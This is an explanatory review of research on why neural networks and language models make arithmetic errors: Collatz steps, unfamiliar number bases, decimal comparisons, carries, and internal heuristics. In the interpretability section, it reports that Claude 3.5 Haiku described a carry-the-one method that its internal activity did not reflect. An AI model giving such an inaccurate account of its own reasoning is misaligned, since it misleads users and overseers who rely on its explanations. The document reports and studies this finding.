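Every correct answer is odd, because the second loop stops only at an odd number. Yet 25% of the base-27 network's answers were even, and these made up 88% of its errors. If the parity of its wrong answers were random, only about half of them would be even, so something was biasing the network toward even numbers.

Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the right one. In about 70% of the errors in most odd bases, the ratio was exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two, so the network had left out one or more halvings. In base 27, the network could halve up to three times after one up-step, twice after two, and only once after three or four. For 99% of the inputs that needed more halvings than that, it answered as if they needed only the most it could manage. By the probabilities above, 21.9% of all odd numbers need at most four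 up-steps but exceed one of these limits. This is close to the measured share of exact power-of-two errors, which was 21.6%.

Correct answers are odd, so in even bases they always end in an odd digit, which a network can easily learn to produce. A network that does this cannot answer with exactly twice the correct number. In base 26, 56% of the network's errors were instead close to a multiple of the correct number, such as 2κ(n) + 1 or 2κ(n) − 13. Another 25% were near multiples with one or two digits missing from the end. The network seems to have learned both a calculation with too few halvings and the regularity that answers end in an odd digit, and to have combined them.

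The remaining errors, which Charton and Narayanan call hard errors, come mainly from numbers that need more up-steps than the network has learned. The base-26 network could perform up to six. For numbers that needed more, 82% of the network's hard errors were close to the result of six up-steps and one halving. For the base-27 network, the equivalent share was 92%, and these errors and the exact multiples together make up about 98% of all its errors.

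The claim that the networks calculated correctly but misjudged the loop lengths in over 90% of failures is based on these counts. It fits the weaker networks better than the best ones. The base-24 network made only 243 errors in 100,000 answers, nearly all on numbers with nine or more up-steps, and 84% of the wrong answers were within 1% of the correct value. In one ten-digit answer, only the sixth and seventh digits were wrong. A missing halving would have doubled the answer, so these small errors look more like local mistakes late in a long calculation.

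### Loop lengths or a list of formulas

A long Collatz step computed with the wrong loop lengths is also a different function. The base-27 network agrees with κ on about 71% of its training data and departs from it in a regular way elsewhere, and proponents of the false-rule view describe the greatest-common-divisor networks in the same way. The network's answers as a whole fit both descriptions, a correct rule misapplied and a different rule. Calling the calculation correct adds the claim that the network's work has parts and that one of them is sound.

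The doubled answers give good reason to hold this view. For fixed loop lengths, the long step reduces to a simple formula. For example, one up-step and three halvings turn n into (3n + 1)/16. The base-27 network also outputs the value of this formula for numbers that need four, five or more halvings, although training never rewarded it for doing so. It computes the formula exactly for numbers of up to twelve decimal digits that it has almost certainly never seen. These results are even, and no training example had an even answer, so the network can't have memorized them. It has applied a calculation it learned on one class of numbers to another class, where that calculation gives the wrong result.

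But the formula also suggests that the network may not run loops at all. The base-27 network handles seven pairs of loop lengths, so it could have learned seven formulas and a way to choose among them from the binary ending. For 53 it would choose (3n + 1)/16 and get 10 without repeating any step. "It halved three times" would then describe how the observer's algorithm produces the formula, while the network would only have chosen the wrong formula. Charton and Narayanan come close to this view when they conclude that the networks learn a collection of functions, one for each pair, and no general algorithm.

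The hard errors are evidence for the list. Starting from 15, the correct calculation goes up through 23, 35 and 53 to 80, and then down to 5. A network limited to three up-steps would stop at 53 and then halve once, giving 26.5. A procedure that halved only even numbers would never do this, but a formula can be applied to any number, and the networks answered with whole numbers close to fractional results like this one. In these cases the calculation is only approximately correct, even given the wrong loop lengths.

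The speed of learning, however, supports this view. When a network learned a new pair, its accuracy on all numbers of that class rose to nearly 100% at once, as if it could already do the general calculation and had only been failing to recognize the class. But (3n + 1)/16 is half of (3n + 1)/8, so a network that had learned one formula would have little more to learn for the next.

To try to separate the two parts of the task, Charton and Narayanan also trained new networks to output k and k′ without calculating the result. If the arithmetic were the main difficulty, this should have been easier. Networks in bases such as 2 and 32, where the lengths are visible in the last digits, reached 100%, but most others did worse than on the full task. The base-30 network got 56% of the pairs right, compared with 89% of the full calculations, and odd-base networks always answered k = 1, k′ = 1. This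 is evidence that the difficulty lies in the loop lengths. It also weakens the claim that a network first estimates the lengths and then uses them, since networks of the same design could not learn to output those lengths. Charton and Narayanan suggest that training gets stuck because the answer "1 and 1" gets at least one number right 75% of the time.

The rarity of long loops in training does not seem to explain the errors. When Charton and Narayanan made every k from 1 to 16 equally common, the odd-base networks got almost nothing right and most of the even-base networks did slightly worse than before. The greatest-common-divisor networks, in contrast, improved when rare cases became more common.

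A more direct test would be to give a network k and k′ along with n. A network with a general calculation should then succeed on pairs of lengths it had never handled, such as one up-step and nine halvings, while a network with a list of formulas should still fail on pairs outside the list.

Catalogues of pupils' errors raise the same question of how to tell a wrong rule from a misapplied correct one. *MalruleLib* (2026), a collection of mistaken procedures in mathematics, includes always borrowing from the next column in subtraction, even when the top digit is large enough. The collection classes this as a wrong rule, but borrowing is a step of the correct method, used here where it is not needed. Whether the pupil has a wrong rule or misapplies a correct one depends on whether one asks about their rule for subtraction or their rule for borrowing.

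### Sums in an unfamiliar base

Misapplication is clearer when the network uses the wrong convention, because the calculation then has an established use of its own. Decimal addition, for example, is the right method for most sums people write down, whereas nobody needs Charton and Narayanan's formula for one up-step and three halvings on its own.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) separates an operation from its conventions by treating a task as a function f applied to an input x under conditions w. For addition problems, f is adding and w includes the number base. A model with a general ability to add should do about equally well when the base changes. A model that has learned only decimal addition will do much worse, and may answer as if the numbers were decimal.

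In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8 and the places are worth 1, 9, 81 and so on. To add 68 and 68, one adds 8 and 8 to get sixteen, which is one nine and seven, so one writes 7 and carries 1. The next column gives 6 + 6 + 1, or thirteen, which is one nine and four. The sum is 147, while a decimal adder would answer 136. For any two two-digit numbers in base 9,

correct answer − decimal answer = c₁ + 10c₂,

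with both answers read as ordinary decimal numbers. Here c₁ is 1 if the right-hand column produces a carry in base 9 and 0 otherwise, and c₂ is the same for the left-hand column. Ignoring the base therefore leads to errors of exactly 1, 10 or 11.

Wu and colleagues gave four language models of the time 1,000 two-digit sums in each of several bases, and named the base in the instructions. Outside base 10, they used only sums for which adding as if in base 10 would give the wrong answer. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step working, GPT-4 was right on 98.2% of the decimal sums and 38.6% of those in base 9. Without that request, it scored 100% and 23.4%, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 scored 99.8% and 0.2%.

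A model might fail because it has not understood the instruction. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked models which number follows a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. Half of the questions involved a carry like this, and the other half used numbers ending in 0, where counting in decimal also gives the right answer. So a model that ignored the base would score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2, a Google model, 53.5%, so both may have been counting in decimal. GPT-4 scored 90%, so it could count in base 9, though it usually could not add in it.

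GPT-4's results also depended on how common each base is. Without step-by-step working, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.4% in base 11, even though 11 is closer to ten. Including sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4% without changing its weights. This suggests that the network could already do much of what base-9 addition requires but did not apply that ability without the examples. Even with them, its score remained below the 99.9% it achieved on decimal sums under the same conditions.

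Models score low in base 9, but only their wrong answers can show that they fell back on decimal. Some models clearly did. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reused the prompt of Wu and colleagues and printed several responses to 66 + 50 in base 7. One gave 116, the decimal sum. Others gave the correct answer, 146, in some cases by converting both numbers to decimal, adding 48 and 35 to get 83, and converting back.

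In a more complicated example from *Patterns Over Principles* (2025), a model was given ten base-9 sums with their answers and had to find the rule behind them. It correctly computed all ten sums in decimal and noted that the given answers were larger. It gave the rule as adding the numbers and then adding 10, which fits only four of the ten examples. The given answers exceeded the decimal sums by 1, 10 or 11, as the formula above requires. The model had therefore done decimal addition correctly, but on base-9 numbers, and then explained the mismatch with a false rule.

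Other errors in unfamiliar bases do not come from applying decimal rules. *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) shows a model adding 3304461 and 1555230 in base 7. The model paired the wrong digits, carried when it should not have, and answered 1355266. The correct answer is 5163021, and adding the numbers in decimal would give 4859691. After training on one other sum, the model used the correct method on this one.

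Models can also adopt a new convention without giving up ordinary addition. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes language models that saw examples such as 4 + 3 = 8 and 3 + 2 = 6 and learned to answer new sums with one more than the usual total. The paper treats this as standard addition followed by a separate step of adding 1. If the models do work this way, the operation stays the same when the convention changes, so the two are separable, as the misapplication view requires.

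More recent models still do worse in unfamiliar bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight reasoning models, with up to 120 billion weights, on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10. They used numbers of one to ten digits and gave each model 32 attempts at every problem. Every model solved every decimal addition at least once, but an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved. For one model with 7 billion weights, the unsolved share rose from 6% for three-digit numbers to 74% for four-digit ones. These models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about what the best models can do.

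Repeated attempts help to show whether a model applies the same convention every time. The smallest model got 8% of the three-digit base-7 additions right on the first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. If it had always treated base 7 as decimal, more attempts would not have helped. With an independent 8% chance on each attempt, it would solve about 93% of the problems within 32, close to the actual result. So this model could follow the right convention throughout a sum but rarely did. The scores don't show whether its wrong answers were mostly decimal sums or mistakes in base-7 arithmetic.

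### Which is larger, 9.11 or 9.9?

Several language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or than 9.8. This is wrong for decimals, because 9.9 equals 9.90. But software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, Bible verse 9:11 comes after 9:9, and 11 September comes after 9 September. In each of these conventions, the part after the separator is a whole number, and 11 is larger than 9. Models are trained on a lot of text that uses these conventions, so they may be applying to decimals a rule that is correct for versions, verses and dates.

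Some of the evidence looks more like a false rule about decimals than a misapplied correct one. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints a response in which Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, compares 9.11 with 9.8. The response identifies the numbers as decimals and then continues, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." That rule works whenever both decimals have the same number of digits after the point, so it would give the right answer in many school exercises. This is only one response, however, so it is weak evidence.

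*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a third explanation, based on how text is split into tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". The review argues that the model compares the last tokens, 11 and 9, and so treats 9.11 as the larger number. On this account, the error comes from the input, as with the adder that lost its thousands digits.

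All three explanations predict similar errors for other numbers. A model that compares the parts after the point as whole numbers should also say that 8.12 is larger than 8.7 and that 3.25 is larger than 3.4. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested this on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a "Q: … A: …" format, the model wrongly chose 9.11 over 9.8 and also failed on 10.9 and 10.11, but it got 8.7 and 8.12, 3.4 and 3.25, and 7.85 and 7.9 right. Five pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but both failures involve a number ending in .11. A general rule about the digits after the point, whatever convention it comes from, does not explain why the model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly.

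Research on the network's internal units suggests a narrower cause. In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examined which units in Llama 3.1 8B contributed to the error. Some responded to text about the September 11 attacks and others to Bible verses. When the researchers switched off the units for Bible verses, the model gave the correct answer. This supports the idea that the model borrows a convention from another domain, but suggests that particular numbers trigger it. It also explains how a model can compare most decimals correctly and still make mistakes with 9.11.

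The wording around the question also affects the answer. Sandoval found that the same model gave the wrong answer every time in the "Q:" and "A:" layout and nearly every time in its normal chat layout, but was always right when only the word "Answer:" followed the question. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, but the model was set to always choose its most probable output, so the repetitions add little to a single run. Even so, a stable false rule about decimals should have produced the error in all three layouts.

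Sandoval then copied part of the network's activity from the layout that worked into one that failed. Each layer of this model divides attention among 32 parallel units called heads. Copying the output of all the heads in layer 10 corrected the answer, while copying in the opposite direction produced the error. Copying any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads was enough, but no set of odd-numbered heads worked. So the network contains what it needs to give the right answer even when it outputs that 9.11 is larger. But the copied activity came from a run that led to the right answer, and may have carried some of that answer instead of restoring a general ability to compare decimals. The repair also failed for 10.9 and 10.11, the only other pair that the model got wrong.

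## The view that a correct rule is carried out unreliably

Some researchers think that large language models make mistakes like a pupil who knows the school method of addition but still gets some long sums wrong, and often gets the same sum right on a second try. If the models' mistakes are execution errors, accuracy should decline gradually as the numbers grow, because a longer sum has more steps that can fail. A false rule like the three-digit adder's would instead cause a sudden drop at the edge of the training domain.

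If each of n risky steps fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 10-step calculation is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With 100 steps, the probability falls to 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states that this formula assumes the steps are independent and equally reliable, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Under these assumptions, about half of all answers are right after 69 steps if the error rate is 1%, and after 693 steps if it is 0.1%. A small gain in the reliability of each step therefore allows much longer calculations.

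### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

The main evidence comes from *AI-rithmetic*, a 2026 study by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google. They generated 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers equally long, and told each model to write only the answer. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A response counted as correct if any number in it was the right sum. Even with this lenient grading, the accuracy of every model without tools fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

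Most of the wrong answers were misalignment errors or close-carry errors. The sum 555555 + 123456 = 679011 can illustrate both.

In a misalignment error, one of the numbers shifts sideways before the addition. If 555555 shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. If 123456 shifts instead, the sum becomes 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115. Bie and colleagues looked for shifts of up to ten places in either direction and required the first six digits of the answer to match the shifted sum, so an answer beginning with 567900 or 179011 would count. They compared only six digits because models tend to make further mistakes later in the answer. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

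In a close-carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These totals include any carry from the right. In the example, the hundreds column is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 and the thousands column is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. Missing the carry from the hundreds gives 678011, and carrying from the thousands by mistake gives 689011. Bie and colleagues looked at the leftmost wrong digit and counted a close-carry error if it was 1 too large and the column to its right added up to 9, or if it was 1 too small and that column added up to 10. If the wrong digits were random, about 2% of errors would meet these conditions.

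The two types account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's were mostly close-carry errors, while GPT-5's and Gemini's were mostly misalignments.

### Shifted numbers and tokens

A misaligned answer such as 5679006 is the exact sum of the wrong pair of numbers, so it looks more like a correct rule applied wrongly than a random error.

The shifts are also partly predictable, because they depend on how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so it gets 12345678 as 123, 456 and 78. When a number's length is a multiple of three, there is no short token at the end. GPT-5 was more accurate at these lengths, especially on long numbers. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell with a period of three digits.

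| Model | Errors explained by the two types | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to three | three places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to three | three places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to three | varies in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | one | one place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | one | one place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | one | one place |

In five of the six models, the most common shift is exactly one token, as would happen with an error in tracking position. But the models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens are not always worse, and the problem may be the mixture of long and short tokens.

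Misalignment could still be called an execution error, because lining up the numbers is the first step of the school method. But it is more likely when the number of digits is not a multiple of three, so it is not purely random, and practice at adding columns would not obviously fix it.

### Do carries fail by chance?

Close-carry errors look much more like chance failures. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and set aside answers with other kinds of error. About one column in five is a close carry, so these sums were typically about 75 digits long. For each model, they chose the failure probability per close carry, p, that made (1 − p)¹⁵ equal to its accuracy on these sums. Because p was fitted to the accuracy, testing the formula required a different measure, the position of the first error. If failures are independent, the probability of exactly i correct close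 carries before the first failure is p(1 − p)ⁱ. A model that could manage only eight close carries would always fail at the ninth.

The observed positions matched this formula well for Gemma 3 27B but less closely for some of the other models. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

This does not show that a model would get the same sum right on another attempt. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal online test updated in June 2026, offers a little evidence on that point. Each model tried seven multiplications five times each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 of the 35 right. With only three failures, it must have solved every problem at least once, including any it sometimes got wrong. As with the repeated attempts at base-7 sums, this counts against a fixed false rule, although a model that switched between a right and a wrong rule could also produce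 mixed results. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors generally differ from one attempt to the next, which is why taking the most common of several answers improves accuracy so much.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest why carries fail where they do. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it has not yet reached. They propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential Φ, and rounds it down to get the carry. For any digit of the answer, Φ is the sum of everything to the right of that digit, measured in units of that digit's place. In 555555 + 123456, the ten-thousands digit has Φ = (5,555 + 3,456) / 10,000 = 0.9011, so there is no carry. The thousands digit has Φ = (555 + 456) / 1,000 = 1.011, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate contains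 random noise with standard deviation σ, it will sometimes land on the wrong side of a whole number:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Digits were off by 1 most often when Φ was close to a whole number and least often when it was halfway between two whole numbers. The formula with σ ≈ 0.05 explained 80% of the variation. The column sums seemed accurate. When the researchers decoded the column sum and the carry from the network's internal activity and combined them, 86.7% of the digits were right. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, but the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

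When two numbers are added, a close carry is a column where Φ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so both studies identify the same risky columns. But Bie and colleagues assign every close carry the same risk, whereas the noise formula makes the risk depend on the distance from the threshold. With σ = 0.05, a model would miss the carry into the thousands digit of 679011 about 41% of the time, but would add an unneeded carry to the ten-thousands digit only about 2% of the time. (The value of σ comes from a different task, so these figures are only illustrative.)

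Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that carry errors are instead systematic, because models look only one column ahead. When two numbers are added, the digits in that column determine the carry unless they sum to 9, in which case the carry depends on columns further to the right. In the example, the hundreds digits 5 and 4 sum to 9, so a model with this limit could miss the carry and answer 678011. The thousands digits 5 and 3 sum to 8, which rules out a carry, so the model should never answer 689011. Noise could produce either mistake. The counts in *AI-rithmetic* do not distinguish between the two explanations, because its column totals include the incoming carry.

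### Small errors that add up

In the threshold account of Raju and Netrapalli, the small inaccuracies that add up come from attention. They propose that at each step the model also attends slightly to irrelevant tokens. Because the same slightly wrong weights act at every step, errors at different steps are related. They report that the simple formula (1 − r)^length fits their data badly, and propose

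accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here c is the length of the task, r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ(s) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) over all positive t, and γ(s, x) is the part of that integral from 0 to x. For q = 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

With r = 0.001, this gives an accuracy of over 99.99% for 10 digits, 67% for 30 and about 10% for 100. Accuracy stays almost perfect up to a certain length because noise below the threshold has no effect on the output, whereas independent errors lower accuracy from the first step.

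Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on three models. The eight tasks included reversing a list, binary addition and multiplying 7,869 by longer and longer numbers, and the formula fitted almost all of them well. The most informative task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, because the prompt contained an explicit algorithm for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, which is hard to explain by a missing procedure.

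The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary decimal addition at all, because that accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths. They then gave it a fixed procedure (list the digits, reverse both lists, pair them up, add each pair, carry, and reassemble the number) in a prompt that avoided the word "addition", and the formula fitted. So this model could follow one procedure with some noise when told to, but its usual way of adding may not be a single procedure.

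The good fits are also limited evidence, because two adjustable parameters can match many curves that start near 100% and then fall. The formula fits equally well on average when c² is replaced with c, which corresponds to unrelated errors. The scores also do not distinguish a missed carry from a misaligned number.

The poor fit of (1 − r)^length does not contradict the finding of independent carry errors in *AI-rithmetic*, which counted only the risky columns and left out misalignments. Studies of longer tasks also find that steps differ in difficulty and that errors at different steps are related. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long puzzles are concentrated on a few hard steps. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 0.758⁴, or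 33.0%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The study attributes this gap to models' tendency to persist in a mistake once they have made it.

### When a longer sum is easier

If the risk of failure p is the same for every column, expected accuracy, (1 − p)ⁿ, can only fall as the number of columns n grows. Yet Bie and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes rose with length. Many of the small rises may be sampling noise, because with 100 sums per length the standard error can be as large as five percentage points. But GPT-5's higher accuracy at every third length is too regular to be noise. Going from 50 digits to 51 adds a column but removes the short tokens at the end, which can more than offset the added risk. The risk of failure therefore depends on how a number is split into tokens as well as on its length.

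The number of carries also predicts errors imperfectly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model on addition with written steps. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but sums built to have long chains of carries were the easiest group, at 96.8% to 100% correct. The hardest group, which the paper calls carry distractors, scored between 65.6% and 73.8%. If every carry were equally likely to cause an error, the sums with long chains should have been among the hardest.

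Noisy carries also explain multiplication errors poorly. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplications to answer without written steps. For products of two-digit numbers, Wen and colleagues' noise formula fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors worse than a flat line did. Over the whole set, this model got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times. In 92.7% of these cases, the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. A carry that is off by 1 would switch the digit between odd and even, so off-by-one carries cannot be the main cause of these errors.

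The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma models of similar size. Chance may still determine when Qwen3.5-2B makes a mistake, but its calculation seems to track parity more reliably than the exact digit, which is not how the school method works.

### Newer models, written steps and tools

The models in *AI-rithmetic* are now more than a year old. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested newer models on 220 problems at the end of October 2026. The problems included 20 sums at each of five lengths from 10 to 1,000 digits, and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The models could reason before answering, within a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives the number of correct sums out of 20 at the three longest lengths, and the total correct for all problems.

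| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits | All 220 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 149 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made no errors on products or on sums of up to 100 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors in 40 sums with 26,000 columns in total, or about one per 9,000 columns. If failures were independent, that rate would still spoil about one 1,000-digit sum in nine. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit looks like an error in one step, while hundreds suggest that the model lost its place in the sum.

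Many of the other failures happened because the model ran out of tokens, not because it calculated wrongly. This was true of 9 of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 failures and of gpt-oss-120b's failures on all 20 of the longest sums. Writing out steps can therefore lower a score. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved 23 problems without chain of thought but only 3 with it, because it ran out of tokens on all the others.

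Written steps seem to make a calculation more reliable for models that can finish it. When Raju and Netrapalli had DeepSeek R1 follow their step-by-step addition procedure, the fitted noise r fell to about a quarter of its value for ordinary addition. Extra text sometimes helps even when it contains no steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% on a multiplication task without written steps, and 100% when the numbers from 1 to 100 were added as filler.

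Tools move the calculation out of the network. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually added the numbers with a short Python program, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not fall substantially. It still made errors when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

Mohsenvand kept the digit calculations in the network but had a conventional program handle the layout. The program arranges the numbers on a sheet and gives a specially trained version of Qwen3.5-0.8B three cells at a time, such as two digits and a carry. The network returns the new digit and carry. Only 2,446 different inputs can occur, and the network handled all of them correctly. This makes p effectively 0, so the length of the sum no longer matters, and the system solved all 220 problems. But the program also keeps the columns aligned, a step where larger models often make mistakes.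 In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent instead wrote digit alignment into a small model's weights, and the model then got every test sum of up to 30 digits right.

The guarantee for the sheet holds only if the network receives nothing but the current view. Mohsenvand proves that if the network can also read earlier steps, as in chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee correctness. For any such set, some possible network passes every test and still makes a mistake in a longer calculation.

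## The view that there is no single rule, only many heuristics

A network can produce right answers by combining many heuristics, without learning a single rule. If a network adds in this way, a wrong answer outside the training domain means that the heuristics for that input were missing, too weak or in conflict. Explaining the error by a false rule assumes that the network learned one rule. The execution-error view assumes this too, because a network can make an error at a step only if it has a procedure with steps.

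### Ranges, remainders and digit patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such heuristics in four language models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. This model represents every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as one token. It had to answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" with a single token, 158, so it could not build up the answer digit by digit.

To find which parts of the network matter, the researchers ran the model on one problem but replaced one part's activity with its activity on a second problem, such as 21 + 17. The part matters if this makes the first problem's answer, 158, less likely or the second's, 38, more likely. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation sign to the last position, where units in the upper half of the network's layers produce the answer. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's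 units, were enough to get the problems right.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the activity of each important unit for all pairs of numbers. One unit was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded to numbers in a certain range, to a certain remainder (such as an even first number), to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. The researchers assigned a unit to a heuristic if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the heuristic covers. By this fairly loose standard, 91% of the important units implemented at least one heuristic.

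Each active unit raises or lowers the scores of possible answers. The units' total contribution to the score of an answer r is

score(r) = sum over n of hₙ × vₙ(r),

where hₙ is the activity of unit n and vₙ(r) is the amount by which each unit of that activity changes the score of r. The answer with the highest score becomes the most probable one.

A simplified example with three invented heuristics shows how partial rules can give an exact answer. Suppose 226 − 68 activates one unit for results from 150 to 179, one for results that end in 8, and one for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two, and only 158 also fits the third. The number 158 therefore gets contributions from all three units, and every other number gets them from at most two.

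To test whether the heuristics cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the units for one type of heuristic. On problems to which that heuristic applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because several other heuristics still supported the right answer. They also tested Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints, by switching off units chosen to match each problem. Removing 25 of these units per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing as many randomly chosen important units did much less harm. Both results already held at the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

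The account explains right answers better than wrong ones. The problems the model got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, contrary to Nikankin and colleagues' initial hypothesis that the model fails when too few heuristics cover a problem. In a sample of 50 problems of each kind, the units' total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower on the failed problems.

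Two features of the study may also have favoured heuristics. The researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves, using patterns that people can recognize. A model that reads 226 as one token also can't easily work column by column, so models that read single digits might use a different method, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge.

### A rough size and an exact last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a similar combination in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal activity using "features", components that are active only occasionally and often correspond to a recognizable idea. They then followed the connections between features while the model added 36 and 59.

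The calculation splits into two paths. In one, features for approximate numbers combine "something near 36" with "something near 60" to produce an estimate near 92. In the other, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" indicates that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer is exact even though the estimate is off by 3.

If the estimate were too low by more than 5, the answer would be 85, with the last digit still right. A pupil who forgets to carry also gets 85, so this error would not show which method the model had used. The model's own explanation would not show this either. When asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features active when it gave the answer were the same as before, with no sign of this procedure.

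The last-digit feature for 6 and 9 also appeared in texts that contain no written sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item was the year. The volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the feature helps determine the year. Another text was a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period began at minute 6 and similar periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that the period would end at minute 45.

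This reuse matters for out-of-domain inputs. If Claude had separate heuristics for sums and citations, practice with sums would be useless in any new kind of text. Marcus's networks had this problem, since what they learned about a digit in the copying task did not carry over to the reversal task. Claude's last-digit table, in contrast, can be used in any text that supplies it with the right two numbers. A collection of heuristics may therefore work in an unfamiliar setting even though none of them is a general rule for addition.

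But the table covers only the digit pairs the model has learned, so it would not by itself help with an unfamiliar symbol for a digit. The model must also recognize that the text calls for addition and find the numbers to add, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this. If it picks the wrong numbers, its heuristics may still add them correctly, and the error will look as if the model misapplied a correct rule.

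The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. Citations are also common in language models' training data, so these examples show reuse across familiar contexts, not success outside the training domain.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested reuse more systematically by giving three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The table shows how many of 2,520 multiplications each model got right.

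| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

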